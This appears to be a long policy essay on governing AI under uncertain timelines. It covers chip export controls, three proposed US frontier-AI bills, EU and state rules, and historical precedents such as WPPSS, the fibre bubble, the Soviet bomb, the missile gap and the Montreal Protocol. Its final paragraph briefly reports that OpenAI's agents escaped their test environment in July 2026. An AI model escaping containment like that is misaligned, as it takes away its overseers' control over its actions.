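The 2023 revision is a good example of adaptation. Nvidia had found a legal way around one part of the rule, and officials closed it about a year after the rule began. The changes since 2025 are harder to defend as learning. The government changed its policy on the H20 between April and the summer of 2025 because it wanted something different in return, not because anyone had discovered that the chip was less useful for AI.

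Ord warns that chip controls that slow China down if AI comes soon may have backfired by 2035, once China has built its own chip industry. He adds in Forethought's essay that China may also have invaded Taiwan by then and cut the West off from its largest source of chips, which would make China's own industry matter even more.

Whether to impose export controls depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that under free trade Chinese labs would always have half as much computing power as American ones. Controls cut that ratio to a tenth in January 2026, but Chinese factories then raise it by 26% a year, so it returns to a half in January 2033 and keeps rising. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, AI has a 63% chance of arriving before then, so the controls would probably help the United States. On Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, they would probably hurt it.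 If the ratio grew by only 15% a year, it would not recover until mid-2037, and the controls would look much better on both forecasts.

The growth rate therefore matters as much as the arrival date, but the controls cause only part of that growth, since China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022. Only the extra growth they cause counts against the controls, and it is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the industry would have grown without them.

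Chips and chipmaking tools call for different policies. A chip sold today can train a model this year, while a tool has to go into a factory that may take years to produce advanced chips in large numbers. A policymaker who expects transformative AI in 2027 should therefore focus mainly on chips. If the expected date is 2038, there is more reason to restrict tools, and the policymaker might even allow some chip sales because they reduce demand for Chinese alternatives. A government that doesn't know the date can keep its tool controls fixed and review its chip limits every year as forecasts change. The US has restricted both since 2022, but most of its recent policy reversals have concerned chips.

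### Three federal bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft.

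Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that its sponsors took only seven weeks to turn the draft's rules on frontier models into a bill, which they introduced on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this version set duties based on the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The new version has no binding federal safety standards, so Congress would have fewer technical rules to update, but the regulator would have less to enforce when a company's own standards are poor.

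Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, who supports the July bill, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He would rely on competing private verifiers who are accountable for results. Verifiers can change their tests faster than Congress can change a law, but if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient.

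Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Officials could consider a new danger in their next decision without amending any rule. But approval at release comes late if the main danger is a lab using the model internally to build the next one. The system would also need enough skilled testers from the start, since a shortage would either delay every release or lead to careless approvals.

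The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on November 19 and are still drafting the text. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI, the testing body, could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or the resources they put into development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Because CAISI would set the limits, it could change them as the evidence changed. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, called the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

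Most of the SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious of the three bills, would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if the new Congress passed it on its first day in January 2027 and the president signed it immediately, those measures would not begin until July 2028. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast implies a substantial chance that the event the act is meant to control will happen before then.

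The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. These powers resemble the dormant testing rules described earlier, and are probably the most valuable part of the bill if AI comes early. But for the first 18 months, the secretary might have to use them without evaluators inside the companies or agreed standards for what counts as too dangerous. Congress could reduce this problem by sending in evaluators before standards are agreed, since evaluators can learn a great deal about a model without standards.

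The executive branch can move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A deadline that close is achievable because auditors already exist and the requirement didn't need a new law. Without a law behind it, a later administration could drop the requirement just as quickly.

### Which adaptive features have worked

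The table measures lead time from final approval to the date when the rule applies.

| Rule | Lead time | What triggers it | How it can change | Revisions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | About 3.5 years for listed uses, 4 for products | Use of the AI system | New EU law; the Commission can add uses | Postponed by 12–16 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 14 months, or 26 for enforcement | General capability; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations or after designation | New EU law; the Commission can change the threshold | Threshold apparently unchanged |
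| SB 53 | 3 months | 10²⁶ operations; revenue for the main duties | New state law, after yearly recommendations | First recommendations due in January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | About a year | Similar to SB 53 | New state law; some rules by its oversight office | Rewritten before it started |
| Chip export controls | Days to months | Chip performance and destination | Commerce Department rule | Frequent, in both directions |
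| FRONTIER Act | Needs a new regulator and outside verifiers | Developer's size, in the July version | New law for duties; verifiers can update tests | Bill revised since July |
| MONITOR Act | Needs a new regulator and outside verifiers | Plan to release an advanced model | Officials decide on each model | None; not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act | 18 months for most measures; emergency halts almost at once | Internal use or release; serious and immediate danger for a halt | CAISI can change limits | None; still an outline |

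Export controls have adapted best, but only in the sense that officials can find and close loopholes. The EU's review of banned practices also worked, but only after the harm was widespread and obvious. The EU's code of practice helped rules for a new kind of model take effect before rules for older, better-understood kinds.

The Commission's power over the compute threshold, California's yearly recommendations and CAISI's proposed limits on growth have so far had little practical effect. It is too early to blame California or CAISI, but the Commission has had more than two years to act. This suggests that the power to revise a rule isn't enough when nobody has a strong reason to use it. Companies pressed for later deadlines, and victims of nudification apps gave legislators a reason to ban the apps, but few people will campaign to lower a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²³.

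A legislature could deal with this by writing a threshold that falls to a third of its previous level each year unless the regulator publishes reasons for not lowering it. The falling threshold would cover more and more small developers, so it would suit light duties such as reporting a model's test results. The regulator could then decide case by case which of those models need stricter safeguards.

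### What changing rules cost companies

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called this "the very last minute" and noted that companies would have to reassess their AI projects. Companies that had gambled on a delay saved money, while those that had prepared on time spent theirs up to 16 months earlier than necessary, on work that may not all fit the eventual standards.

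That gamble will tempt more companies next time. Suppose preparing for a deadline costs €1 million, being unprepared costs €3 million if the deadline holds, and a postponement makes the early work worthless. Preparing is then the better choice only if the deadline has more than a one-in-three chance of holding. Each postponement lowers companies' estimates of that chance. If many of them stop preparing, the industry will again be unready, and legislators will again have a good reason to delay.

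The delay also enlarges an exemption. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies now have 12 to 16 more months to get systems onto the market under this rule. The exemption also gives them a reason to keep an old design, even if a new one would be safer. Fast progress in AI limits the damage, since few customers will want a 2027 hiring tool in 2032, but medical devices can stay in use for much longer.

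Sudden tightening can be more expensive still. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with the previous rule, and when the United States restricted it in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use as planned. Governments can't avoid all such losses if they want to respond to new evidence, and a chipmaker that designs products just inside a limit should expect the limit to move. But governments can announce when they will review a rule and what evidence would lead them to change it. An AI developer could plan much more easily around a threshold that falls every January than around one that might change in any month or not at all.

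## Earlier technologies planned on uncertain forecasts

Most AI laws and compute contracts are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out, but planners' mistakes with older technologies are now visible. The table uses the same four questions to compare eight plans that people made before they knew how fast a technology would develop, how dangerous it was or what their rivals were doing.

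| Plan | What planners expected | What they committed to | How they could revise it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power stations, 1970s | Demand would keep growing by about 7% a year | Large coal and nuclear plants | Cancel plants and lose the money already spent | Growth fell to 2.6%, and utilities cancelled over 100 nuclear units |
| Fibre networks, late 1990s | Internet traffic would double every 100 days | New long-distance networks | Leave fibre unused or upgrade it later | Traffic doubled about once a year, and the industry crashed |
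| US response to the Soviet atomic bomb, 1946–49 | A first bomb, most probably in mid-1953 | Control of uranium and equipment exports | Regular new estimates | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
| US response to Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | 140–200 long-range missiles by mid-1961 | Faster US missile programmes | New estimates, helped by satellite photographs | The Soviet Union had 25 at most, but the US build-up continued |
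| Recombinant DNA rules, from 1976 | Possible new diseases, with unknown odds | Strict laboratory containment | A standing committee could propose changes | The US relaxed the rules from 1978 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Damage to the ozone layer, of uncertain size | Halving the use of the main chemicals | Scheduled reviews and binding adjustments | Rich countries largely phased them out by 1996 |
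| Whaling Convention, 1946 | Whale stocks that could support regular hunting | Limits on catches | A vote, but members could opt out | Limits stayed too high and several species collapsed |
| Semiconductor roadmap, 1992–2016 | Steadily smaller chip components | Research by chipmakers and their suppliers | Regular new editions | The industry met or beat many of its targets |

These cases are famous because they ended very well or very badly, so they can't show how often any kind of plan succeeds. A survey of US regulation by McCray, Oye and Petersen gives a better idea of how often governments manage to build revision into their rules.

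### Power stations for demand that never came

Between 1960 and 1972, US electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year. Most utilities forecast demand by extending that trend, without allowing for economic growth or the price of electricity, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, part of a 1984 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment. From 1973 to 1982, demand grew by only 2.6% a year.

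Power stations take so long to build that this error had time to compound. At 7.1% a year, demand rises by 41% in five years and doubles in ten. At 2.6%, it rises by 14% in five years and 29% in ten. A utility that built for the old trend would have had about 24% too much capacity after five years and 54% too much after ten.

Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, over twice as many as the coal units they cancelled. They had already spent almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, at just 26 of the abandoned sites. Coal plants took 40–50% less time to build, so a utility could wait longer before ordering one. Despite the cancellations, average spare capacity above peak demand rose from about 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982.

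Bad demand forecasts were only one cause of the collapse in reactor orders. The real cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold between plants finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s. The American Physical Society also blames long construction times, tighter safety standards and political opposition. Even a perfect demand forecast, which would have prevented many of the orders, would not have made the remaining plants cheap.

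The worst failure was in the Pacific Northwest, where the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a group of public utilities, set out to build five nuclear plants. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, small utilities got their forecasts from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold them electricity. They passed these to an industry committee, which added up the figures and reported the total back to Bonneville. Some of the apparent agreement among utilities therefore came from their shared use of Bonneville's forecasts. AI forecasts have a similar weakness when several groups rely on the same computer model.

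In July 1976, 88 utilities signed take-or-pay contracts for the fourth and fifth plants, which obliged them to pay even if WPPSS never finished building. Seattle turned down a tenth of the output that same month. An environmental group had dropped a lawsuit against the city in return for an independent study of future electricity demand. The study found that people would use less electricity as its price rose, and that conservation could replace some new power stations.

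Bonneville had similar evidence. Just before the signing deadline, its own consultants reported that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating it with new nuclear plants. Bonneville let the utilities sign and held back the report until October.

The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. WPPSS had avoided charging customers during construction by borrowing to pay the interest on its earlier debt. By March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for the last two plants went to interest. WPPSS abandoned both plants the following January. Washington's supreme court then ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal power to sign the contracts, and in August 1983 WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

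The SEC (1988), the US financial regulator, called the WPPSS default the largest default of publicly issued securities in the history of the country's capital markets. Bondholders got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. WPPSS completed only one of its five plants. Courts upheld the contracts for the first three, so Bonneville's customers still paid $87 million in 2020 for the two of those that were never finished.

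Today's compute contracts also include take-or-pay minimums, and some of Anthropic's chip financing adds unpaid interest to the debt. The WPPSS default shows that suppliers are at risk as well as labs, because a take-or-pay promise is worth little if the buyer can't pay or a court cancels it. But a data centre takes a year or two to build, while the one completed WPPSS plant took about 12 years, so a lab doesn't have to forecast nearly as far ahead. A lab can also rent out spare chips, which WPPSS couldn't do with its unfinished reactors. But the completed plant still produces electricity four decades later, and today's chips will be obsolete long before they reach that age.

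### Fibre for traffic that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Commerce Department repeated an estimate from UUNET, a large internet network company, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold in three years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that traffic had been roughly doubling every year, which is an eightfold increase over three years.

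The claim had some basis, since traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996. But simple arithmetic should have shown that this couldn't last. Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, calculated what would have happened if traffic had doubled every three months for six years from the end of 1994. Even on a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have had to use about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

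Companies also confused traffic with capacity. Odlyzko later recalled in *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, a post to a mailing list of network engineers, that most of UUNET's claims between 1998 and 2000 seemed to be about capacity. At the end of 2000, Mike O'Dell of UUNET wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. If both trends held, the share of capacity in use would fall by three-quarters in a year. Anyone who mistook capacity growth for growth in demand would have seen a reason to build even more.

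The telecommunications boom began in 1997 and turned to bust in 2000. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue that this episode can be understood only in light of changes in technology and regulation, which made forecasts highly uncertain. The traffic myth encouraged companies to overbuild. Better optical equipment also let each fibre carry much more data, so network capacity could exceed demand even if the traffic forecast was accurate.

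The waste was probably smaller than commonly claimed. Carriers were popularly said to have "lit", or put into use, only 5% of their fibre. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* traces that claim to a confusion with a different figure, the 3% of capacity that carriers used on average. The Merrill Lynch study in question had put lit fibre at 35%. Low average use isn't always waste either, because people pay for fast connections that, like their computers, sit idle most of the time.

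Some companies kept their options open. Carriers often laid four empty pipes and pulled fibre through only one, so they could add better fibre later without digging again. This resembles the advice to secure a data-centre site early and order the chips late.

Long contracts did less well, and better forecasts wouldn't have helped. Companies still sold capacity on undersea cables for 25 years at a time. Odlyzko pointed out that when traffic doubles every year, a customer needs almost ten times as much capacity after three years, and the original link is hardly worth keeping. He thought buyers should write off a 25-year contract over about three years. Some of Anthropic's compute obligations run to 2045, and they raise the same question of whether the capacity will stay worth keeping, even if demand for AI grows exactly as the company hopes.

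AI investors have better evidence of demand than fibre investors did, because Anthropic publishes its revenue and customers pay mostly for what they use. AI labs can also use spare capacity for research, whereas fibre companies had no similar use for theirs. But investors can still repeat UUNET's mistake by treating labs' data centre orders as proof of customer demand.

### A Soviet bomb four years early

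US intelligence analysts had to forecast the Soviet Union's progress toward its first atomic bomb without seeing that progress. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates.

| Date of estimate | When analysts expected a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
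| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, but most probably mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Same as in July 1948 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. American estimates of when this would happen had become "more precise but less accurate", as Steury puts it. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. According to the National Security Archive, analysts repeated their mid-1953 estimate in a paper more than three weeks after the test, and three days before President Truman announced it.

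The main mistake was about uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's rich ore and had restricted exports of equipment for processing it, so analysts thought shortages would slow the Soviet Union. Their figures for Soviet reserves came from pre-war geological surveys. By 1946, however, the Soviets were mining poorer but usable ore in the Urals.

The analysts had evidence that the figures were wrong. A source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore for such a programme, and kept their estimate.

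The June 1947 estimate was much more accurate than the later ones. As a worst case, analysts assumed that the Soviets had just started a small experimental reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and would progress at the same rate from there. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb test, so the analysts estimated January 1950 for the first Soviet test. They were nearly right about the pace, since the Soviets took 32 months, but the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, five months earlier than they assumed.

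The worst-case date was therefore about four months too late, and the "most probable" date was nearly four years too late. A planner who had prepared for the worst case would have been almost ready, which supports planning for early arrival. But even the earliest date was too late, which shows how easily forecasters can make a range too narrow.

AI forecasters face a problem much like the uranium one. Outsiders often judge Chinese AI by how many advanced chips Chinese labs can get, and the US restricts those chips much as it once restricted uranium equipment. Chip counts are a useful guide, but a lab can make up for poorer chips with better algorithms or by copying a rival, and an analyst who is sure about the chip count may dismiss evidence that this is happening. The comparison is weaker for Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can test them once they are released. Washington had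 no way to test a Soviet bomb before it exploded, and unreleased models are still hidden from outsiders in a similar way.

### Missiles that weren't there

Eight years after the Soviet bomb, US intelligence made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, US analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. A 1968 review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a set of internal papers, traces how the estimates changed.

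In February 1960 analysts were predicting 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. They disagreed about where in that range the number would fall, and the Air Force's intelligence chief expected it to be near the top. But every member of the board responsible thought more than 200 was unlikely, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. In September 1961 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, less than a fifth of the earlier low estimate, and later decided that even this was somewhat high.

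The CIA had good information about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production. According to a draft briefing from February 1961, analysts would have preferred not to give any numbers but felt they had no choice because the threat was so serious. They had consulted about 40 outside experts in 1958 and 1959, but this didn't help much because the experts lacked that evidence too.

Analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union would build missiles about as fast as it could. The 1968 review concludes that Soviet leaders had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs while they worked on a better type. AI forecasters can make the same mistake if they estimate how quickly a rival could build a dangerous system and assume it will build one that quickly, since the rival may have other priorities.

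The missile estimates improved so suddenly partly because satellite photographs could show whether launchers existed. Satellite photographs can also show large data centres, but not which model is running inside, so counting AI data centres would be a much weaker guide to what a rival can do.

### Did bad forecasts cause the arms build-up?

The United States began major arms build-ups both after underestimating Soviet weapons progress and after overestimating it. After the surprise of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, President Truman decided in January 1950 to press ahead with the hydrogen bomb. That April, a government review known as NSC-68 called for a large expansion of American forces. In early 1961, while official estimates of Soviet missiles were still far too high, President Kennedy sped up US missile programmes.

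The mistaken forecasts of the Soviet bomb explain less of the American response than the timing suggests. With a perfect forecast, the United States would still have faced a nuclear-armed rival in August 1949. Americans might have been less shocked, and their government might have started work on a stronger weapon sooner. Military spending rose most steeply only after the Korean War began in June 1950, and that war had nothing to do with the date of the bomb.

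The missile gap allows a better test, because analysts corrected their mistake while the build-up was under way. If the estimate had been the main cause, the build-up should have shrunk once the gap disappeared. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says that better intelligence allowed policymakers to "shift gears", but the United States still had 1,054 ICBMs by 1967.

The CIA's 1968 review concluded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis but had not caused it. It put more blame on Soviet achievements and on politicians who compared estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the American build-up continued after the estimates were corrected, which supports it. The overestimate probably helped Kennedy speed up the build-up, and the correction had less political force.

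As in the AI race, rivalry seems to have mattered more than the forecasts. A forecast that a rival is further away than expected doesn't necessarily calm a government, which can use the extra time to extend its lead. If the rival turns out to be closer, the government can say it has to catch up. Better intelligence is still useful, but governments would need to agree in advance on what they would stop doing if a threat proved smaller than they feared.

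The comparison is too simple because the United States in 1961 had no commercial reason to build missiles, whereas AI labs would keep developing models to sell even if the rivalry with China disappeared.

### Recombinant DNA: strict first, then looser

Some planners have revised their commitments in an orderly way. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to end the pause for most experiments, with stricter precautions for work that seemed more dangerous. Researchers would still avoid the riskiest experiments.

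The US National Institutes of Health turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. The agency could change the rules without a new law, on the advice of a standing committee. Further studies suggested that the weakened bacteria most laboratories used were very unlikely to survive and spread outside. The agency relaxed the rules in 1978 and exempted most experiments over the next few years.

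Biologists had acted because they couldn't rule out the danger, much as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards. Their rules were relaxed when the evidence was reassuring, which shows that early precautions need not be permanent. But nobody knows whether the rules prevented any accidents. The danger may have been tiny, in which case the early rules mostly delayed useful research.

Biologists could also keep testing the same strain of bacteria, while AI developers replace their models every few months, so a reassuring test of one model is weak evidence about the next. The 1974 pause lasted only about seven months, when the field had almost no commercial products and the agency overseeing it paid for much of the work. No government has that much financial power over frontier labs.

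### Ozone and whales

When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but hadn't fully established that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and sprays, were the cause. Governments agreed to cut the main CFCs by half by the end of the 1990s. They scheduled a review for 1990 and another at least every four years, and expert panels would report before each one.

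The most useful part of the treaty is its adjustment procedure, which lets members tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds all members about six months after official notice, without another ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

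An adjustment procedure doesn't guarantee success, though. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, also found provisions for revising decisions in the International Whaling Convention and in the 2002 UN resolution on Iraq's weapons. The resolution didn't prevent war in March 2003. The whaling commission had scientific advisers and could change its catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but for years it allowed more hunting than its scientists advised. Any country could exempt itself from a new limit by objecting. Several species had collapsed by 1982, when the commission agreed to pause commercial whaling.

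The ozone treaty had no such opt-out from adjustments, and it had other advantages. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could earn money from substitutes. Members restricted trade with non-members, and poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, financial help. Scientists can also detect CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they reported new emissions of a banned CFC years after production was supposed to have ended.

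An AI agreement could copy the adjustment procedure. Countries might ratify a general limit once, then tighten it within months by a vote based on expert advice. That would suit a compute threshold much better than a new treaty every time algorithms improve. But four years between reviews would be far too long, and AI leaves nothing in the atmosphere for scientists to measure. A refrigerator still keeps food cold with a different coolant, whereas labs under a strict limit would have to give up some capability.

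### The roadmap that chipmakers followed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. The US semiconductor industry published its first shared roadmap in 1992, and other countries joined later in the decade. Each edition set out what chips would need about 15 years ahead and marked the problems nobody yet knew how to solve.

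Forecasts of progress in chips helped bring about that progress by changing what companies did. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs at about the same time. A company that makes only one of these has little reason to finish early if the others won't be ready, so a shared date helps all of them to invest. Chipmakers also tried to beat the forecast date, and in the late 1990s they moved from a new generation about every three years to one every two.

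Moore's prediction had already held reasonably well for decades before the roadmap, which probably helped to keep the trend going. The roadmap was less successful where chipmakers ran into physical limits, as when processors' clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because the chips ran too hot. The organisers published their last edition in 2016, when few companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

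Chipmakers were forecasting their own work, whereas the Northwest's utilities were forecasting their customers' behaviour. A shared target can speed up the planners' own work, but it can't make customers buy the result. AI labs make both kinds of forecast. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 may help to bring one about, while its revenue forecasts depend on its customers.

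A safety roadmap could use the same effect. If labs agreed on when they would need data centres that could resist foreign spies, equipment makers could start designing for that date. But a shared timetable for AI capabilities could encourage labs to race in the same way. Chipmakers that beat their roadmap faced mostly commercial risks, whereas a lab that reaches a capability target early may do so before its safety work is ready.

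### How often rules adapt as planned

McCray and colleagues looked for "planned adaptation" in US federal regulation, mainly on health, safety and the environment. A programme qualified only if the government had committed in advance to re-examining a rule and had made a systematic effort to collect new evidence for the review. They asked lawyers and officials for examples and searched earlier reports, which gave them 32 initiatives. Health, safety or environmental agencies ran 19 of these, and other agencies ran four. The remaining nine covered the whole government.

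Only five of the 32 qualified. More than half failed because the researchers couldn't confirm that they had happened or had changed anything important. These included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the others changed rules without gathering evidence. A road-safety programme carefully studied the effects of old rules but didn't seem to use the results to change them.

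Five out of 32 is 16%, but that overstates how common planned adaptation is, because the researchers looked for initiatives that people already described as reviews rather than sampling rules at random. Their search was informal, so they may also have missed some good examples.

| Programme | How it learns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air-quality standards | Scientific review every five years, with outside experts | Reviews ran late, and some started only after lawsuits |
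| Aircraft safety | Independent teams investigate every civil aviation accident | Much of the learning comes after a crash |
| Medicines | Doctors report side effects after approval | Busy doctors had little incentive to report them |
| Human nutrition | Panels of scientists update recommended intakes | Lost its core funding and now depends on sponsors |
| Animal nutrition | Scientific reports on about 30 species | Funding declined, so reviews became irregular |

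Air-quality rules are the closest precedent for what AI regulators need. Early US standards measured all the particles in the air. When research showed that small particles did more harm, regulators began to measure only those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. They changed what they measured as well as how much they allowed. An AI regulator might similarly have to replace training compute with a better measure of danger. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform scheduled reviews of the standards, because a fixed review date gives scientists and funders a reason to have evidence ready in time.

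McCray and colleagues found that when agencies adapted their rules, outsiders had usually forced them to. Congress, for example, required the Environmental Protection Agency to review air-quality standards regularly. Agencies worry that changing a rule will make them look weak or use up money they need for new rules. Companies may prefer a stable rule to a better one that keeps changing, and campaigners may fear that industry will outspend them each time an agency reopens a rule. The European Commission has apparently never used its power to change its compute threshold, which may be another example of this reluctance.

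All five programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, used to be part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics had accused regulators of resisting the investigators' advice. Bonneville had not separated these roles in 1976, when it commissioned a study of electricity savings and then withheld the result. Most frontier labs still both assess their own models and decide what to do about them.

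Oye and Petersen later helped to organise a 2016 conference on this kind of regulation. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on the conference, which covered driverless cars, synthetic biology and medicine. The NTSB's approach may be the most promising of the older ones for AI. A five-year review could miss several generations of AI models, but accident investigators don't need to predict when something will go wrong. They need trained staff, access to the wreckage and enough independence to publish what they find. The NTSB has made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the relevant authorities have adopted more than 80% of them.

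A similar body for AI could have started investigating as soon as OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. But aviation can learn from crashes because even a terrible one leaves the rest of the world able to fix the problem. If the worst AI accident might leave no one able to do that, investigators would have to learn as much as they could from near misses, and labs would have to report them.
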